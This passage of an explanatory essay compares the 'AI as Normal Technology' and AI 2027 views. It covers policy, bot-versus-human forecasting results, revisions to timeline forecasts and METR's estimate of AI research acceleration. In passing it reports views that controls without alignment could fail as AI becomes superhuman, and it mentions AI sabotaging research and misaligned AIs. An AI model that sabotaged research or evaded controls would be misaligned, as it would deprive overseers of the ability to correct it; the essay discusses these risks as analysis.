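Since they do not expect experts to reach agreement, and think AI risk probabilities too poorly grounded to base policy on, Narayanan and Kapoor look for measures that remain useful if their assumptions are wrong. Their main strategy is resilience, which means acting now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments. Much of it is worth doing under any view of AI:

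- protecting a free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy
- building technical expertise in government and requiring transparency from AI developers
- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
- helping defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI

"AI as Normal Technology" also recommends promoting competition, open model releases and a variety of regulators. These measures help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so the essay advises pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

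Reducing uncertainty is a policy goal in its own right. Governments could fund research into how criminals actually use AI, about which very little is known, and require companies to report how AI is used and when it fails. They could also tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help policymakers make decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation policies, which limit who can build or hold powerful AI models. These policies include licensing, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits are nearly impossible to enforce because the necessary knowledge has already spread and training costs keep falling. They also expect the limits to do harm. If a few companies supply every model, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers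 can study the models closely, and defenders may lose tools that find software flaws before attackers do.

If AI is a normal technology, the most serious dangers come from people and organisations using it for their own ends, through surveillance, exploitation or the concentration of wealth and power. Central control over AI would then strengthen the actors most able to abuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise often fails because containing a superintelligence calls for restricting AI to a few organisations, while guarding against abuse of normal AI calls for spreading it widely. A weak licensing scheme, for example, could concentrate the market and still not contain a superintelligence.

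The AI Futures Project doubts that wide distribution helps a government respond to shocks. Tightening sanctions on a terrorist group, for example, is easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. If the attackers' and defenders' AIs are all misaligned, giving more people access protects nobody. The group also denies wanting to ban open-source AI while leaving large companies alone, since it expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities first. It suggests that a US-China agreement to slow down would reduce both misalignment and the concentration of power. That would avoid the dilemma, but it would need international coordination, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider very unlikely.

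### Forecasting and persuasion

Two of the essay's predictions are specific enough to check. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think chance limits performance in both fields and skilled people are already near that limit. The AI 2027 team saw no reason for the limit to lie at today's human level, though they allowed that it might for forecasting.

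The closest test comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

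Bots have done better against individuals. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Four weeks earlier, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) showed a bot leading the summer contest with 661 points to the best human's 621. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year before that the best models could not compete with the best people.

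In a third comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The institute described this as parity rather than outperformance, and cautioned that it had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, but entrants see the market's own estimate, and most would score better by copying it.

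The prediction still holds as worded, because AI has caught up with teams of trained people but has not clearly passed them. The contests are an imperfect test, since they cover much more than geopolitics. Metaculus's spring questions included Tesla's deliveries and a possible stock market listing by OpenAI. Parity also fits both sides' expectations for now. The bots should level off about here if people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, and pull ahead over the next few rounds if they are not.

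Narayanan and Kapoor have since added that advances in AI will also improve the human side of the comparison. That is reasonable, but if the human team can consult the best AI forecaster, the prediction becomes almost impossible to refute. Another gap may matter more for planning, because choosing between policies requires predicting how one event would change the chances of another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judged that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, but listed this kind of prediction as a remaining challenge.

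The persuasion prediction depends on how much people lose by complying. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed earlier experiments in which an AI tried to change people's beliefs or get them to give a £20 bonus to charity. They did not think either showed that AI could talk people into something dangerous, since people lose nothing by changing their minds and often donate willingly. By that standard, the prediction could still hold even if an AI won more arguments than a champion debater or raised more money than a professional fundraiser. A direct test would have to lead people into harming themselves, which no ethics board should allow. Real frauds would provide better evidence, because the victims lose by complying, but the essay does not specify how large a loss would count.

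### What both sides agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The article grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

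The article uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. The writers share these expectations:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology and spread gradually.
- Strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be normal.
- AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
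- AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland only barely agreed about 2029, as their median dates for strong AGI were then 2030, 2033 and 2035. The group also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. De Neufville notes that language models now solve important open problems in mathematics, so that expectation already looks too cautious, at least for that field.

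They agree on policy as well:

- Alignment remains unsolved, so developers need both alignment research and controls that work without it.
- Present AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems on its own.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and the law should protect whistleblowers.
- Governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
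- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Despite these shared policies, the two sides expect very different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 forecasts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and that controls without alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is in use within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. When the article appeared, the group was working on measurements that could show in advance which future is coming.

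## How the forecast has fared and what weight it should have in plans

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment published ten months after AI 2027, compares the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gives each prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure that a July update raised to about 75% using more data. Most of the predictions without numbers, such as impressive but unreliable AI agents, were on schedule.

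The predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue hit about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original timeline model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the website.

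The authors graded their own predictions, and the overall result depends on how they averaged the grades. Averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the method that gave the lower figures, which makes generous grading less of a concern. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

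### Three revisions in eight months

The authors pushed their dates back during 2025, then brought them forward three times in 2026. By then they were forecasting an "automated coder", a milestone close to the superhuman coder. The automated coder arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
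|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, revised its forecast mainly because time horizons were growing faster than assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement about the threshold, and similar judgements had moved the original model's results by years.

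The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), reduced the model's reliance on time horizons. It acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. The preferred method now starts from how much AI speeds up programmers, and counts doublings of the part of the speed-up above 1. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2x, which makes that part 1. An automated coder would need 20x, so the part above 1 would have to grow to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, it would reach 19 in May 2028.

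This method is much less sensitive to the shape of the curve, but its starting point is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4x in a survey, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x. The METR study probably understated the effect, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The forecasters estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Their forecasts assumed that companies would move as fast as they technically could.

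Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. This is a harder milestone than an automated coder, and even Kokotajlo had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

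### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the November forecast more than anything else did. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

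The main public measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities.

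METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 1.7 and calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's multipliers, such as Agent-1's 50%, apply only to algorithmic progress, so they correspond to smaller gains in overall progress.

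Outsiders cannot check most of the case. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR disclosed that the company had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the argument. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reported that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

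Public models alone give weaker evidence of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading no longer fits the data once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

### How much of the credit belongs to AI

The 80% matters as much as the doubling, because only the part that AI causes can feed back into faster AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI were among the redactions. Cotra then worked out how much AI would have to help each researcher for the claim to be true:

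1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra used 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
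3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help over time, perhaps 10 times by now.

Anthropic employees had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with that figure. But the economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts both numbers. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he calculated that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculated that this answer implies AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

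Tadepalli suspects that computing power for experiments explains much of the rest. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and if that computing power grew at twice the usual rate, overall progress could speed up by 24% without any extra help from AI.

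This is a serious gap in the public evidence. OpenAI's survey does not fill it, because the survey covered a different company and its respondents considered giving up the newest models for GPT-5.2, which was itself useful. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be larger than the survey implies. The 1.7 figure is best treated as an informed guess with a wide range, which includes values below 1.3 that would be much less alarming.

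### What happened to the date and to the models

The evidence from November makes 2027 look more plausible than it did at the start of the year, when progress was well behind the scenario's schedule, but it does not show that superintelligence will follow. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that this automation will set off an accelerating loop. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in computing power counts against the view that chips already limit everything, though chips could still become the limit at a higher speed. Tadepalli adds that METR measured only AI research, and that AI might still struggle in fields where it cannot easily collect data.

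The researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

The forecasters' models have fared worse than their date. In August even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Either the model missed badly or METR's figure is wrong, in which case the model may be fine but the new forecast loses its main support. Lifland and colleagues took the model to be at fault and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only the model's runs that matched METR's figure, the median for a superhuman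 AI researcher moved to February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well moved the median later again, so the result depends heavily on one or two uncertain measurements.

None of this makes the April 2025 simulation sound. Its authors had already replaced it, and they changed their minds because of a measurement from inside one company, not because of the original superexponential curve. Titotal's objections to the code and the curve will still be correct even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

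But a bad model is no reason to expect slow progress. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better, and those who had slightly overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies. A reader who rejected AI 2027's arithmetic in 2025 and adopted the superforecasters' view would have replaced a flawed model with forecasts that were too low.

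### Choosing without a good model

People basing life decisions on AI 2027 troubled titotal most. The authors replied that anyone making a long-term choice assumes some timeline, even if they don't state it, so a flawed model is better than none. Lifland's example was that someone who enrols in law school is making a forecast about AI, because they assume the world will still need new lawyers when they graduate.

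A student who began a three-year law degree in autumn 2025 would graduate in 2028. Corrections to the timeline model moved its median date for a superhuman coder from before that graduation to more than a year after it. By the student's second year, the authors were forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, again before graduation. The authors are right that the student cannot avoid relying on some forecast, but that does not show that consulting this one would have helped.

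titotal advised people to choose plans that can survive extreme uncertainty. Gregory Lewis, who has worked on biosecurity, took a position in between in the discussion under titotal's post: the model deserves a little weight, as one of many. This is the better answer to "a flawed model is better than none", because a forecaster seldom has only one model to consult. The authors have since moved in the same direction. In August, each of them gave separate weights to three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue. The methods agreed closely on the date, but all three then missed the acceleration that METR reported in November.

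AI 2027's website defends the scenario differently, comparing it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Such an exercise can be useful even if no war follows its script. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote AI 2027 because they knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. The wargame comparison is sound, but it supports the scenario's usefulness rather than its date. A wargame can expose a shortage of missiles whether the war comes in 2027 or 2035, and the scenario's questions about who would notice an AI sabotaging research, or who would vote on slowing down, don't depend on the year either.

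### When a change in the forecast changes the choice

Some decisions depend heavily on the probability of short timelines and others hardly at all. As an illustration, suppose that a measure gains b if powerful AI arrives soon and costs c if it does not. With p as the probability that it arrives soon, the expected value is

p · b − (1 − p) · c

This is positive when p is greater than c/(b + c). The table uses invented payoffs. The first two probabilities are for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, before and after the authors corrected the timeline model. The third is close to Erdil's figure, though he forecast a different event.

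| Probability of "soon" | Gain 10, cost 1 | Gain 1, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | +5.05 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +2.30 | −0.40 |
| 20% | +1.20 | −0.60 |
| Break-even | 9% | 50% |

Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies might resemble the first case. It does little harm if AI develops slowly and could matter a great deal if AI develops quickly. Neither the fall from 55% to 30% nor siding with Erdil changes the decision. Leaving a doctorate to work on an urgent problem might resemble the second case, if the loss from being wrong is about as large as the gain from being right. The same fall then reverses the decision, and a coding error in somebody else's simulation could lead a student to give up a degree.

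In these terms, titotal advises looking for measures with a low break-even point. This works well for governments, which can usually find such measures. A student may have no such option, because guessing wrong about AI means losing years whether they stay in school or leave.

The example treats "soon" as a single outcome, but a two-year project that would be useful if AI arrives in 2029 would be too late if it arrives next summer. The example also ignores the option to wait. A student who can defer for a year may learn more from the next few METR measurements than from any forecasting model available now. It also leaves out that a research field can put some people on problems that need two years and others on problems that need ten, then adjust the proportions when the evidence changes.

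### If the probability means nothing

In the fourth part of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability needs some grounding before anyone bases policy on it. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI risk have neither a useful set of similar past events nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more.

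The payoffs are also uncertain. Nobody can reliably measure what society loses by restricting AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation could make a catastrophe more likely, which would turn an apparent gain into a loss. The payoffs also depend on values. Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it also prevents all future lives. If preventing extinction counts as a gain of a million and restricting AI as a loss of 1, the break-even probability is about one in a million, and the formula would justify nearly any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which does not require agreement on the numbers.

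This objection applies most strongly to laws that restrict people who reject the forecast. A government that bans open-weight models needs better grounds than the intuitions of a few forecasters. The objection is weaker for personal choices, since a student has to decide something and only has to satisfy herself. It also applies to resilience to some extent. Preferring resilience to an immediate pause makes more sense if superintelligence next year is unlikely, so that choice still depends on a rough estimate of how likely it is.

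Measurement can narrow the dispute. METR's index of benchmark scores is evidence about what has already happened, and the transparency requirements that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would produce more such evidence. But the 80% share was a guess based mostly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine, which is the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

### Plans that change the outcome

The break-even formula also assumes that the plan does not affect the probability or the size of the harm. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputed the scenario's account of the harm. He thought it gave the attacking AI extraordinary new powers while leaving human defences much as they are today. If AI has transformed medicine, he argued, people should also have better air filtering, faster detection of new diseases and more secure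 software. Buterin had longer timelines than AI 2027, but this argument does not depend on them. It favours spreading defensive technology widely, and implies that relying on one well-meaning company or country getting far ahead of the rest is riskier.

Acting on short timelines could also make them shorter. An official who believes that superintelligence is a year or two away, and that China is only months behind, may decide to speed up. Chinese officials could do the same, leaving both countries less time for safety work. In the scenario, the committee that votes on a slowdown faces this pressure, so the authors clearly understood the danger. They advise against racing, and in a November post they called for a pause across the industry followed by an international agreement. But they also warned in that post that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher,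 and a reader who already favours a race could take that as a reason for tighter security and more speed.

A plan that depends on a treaty has to preserve the chance of getting one. Patel reported that Kokotajlo and Erdil, despite their different forecasts, both thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global agreement on superintelligence. They also agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either one was high enough to require a sensible plan.
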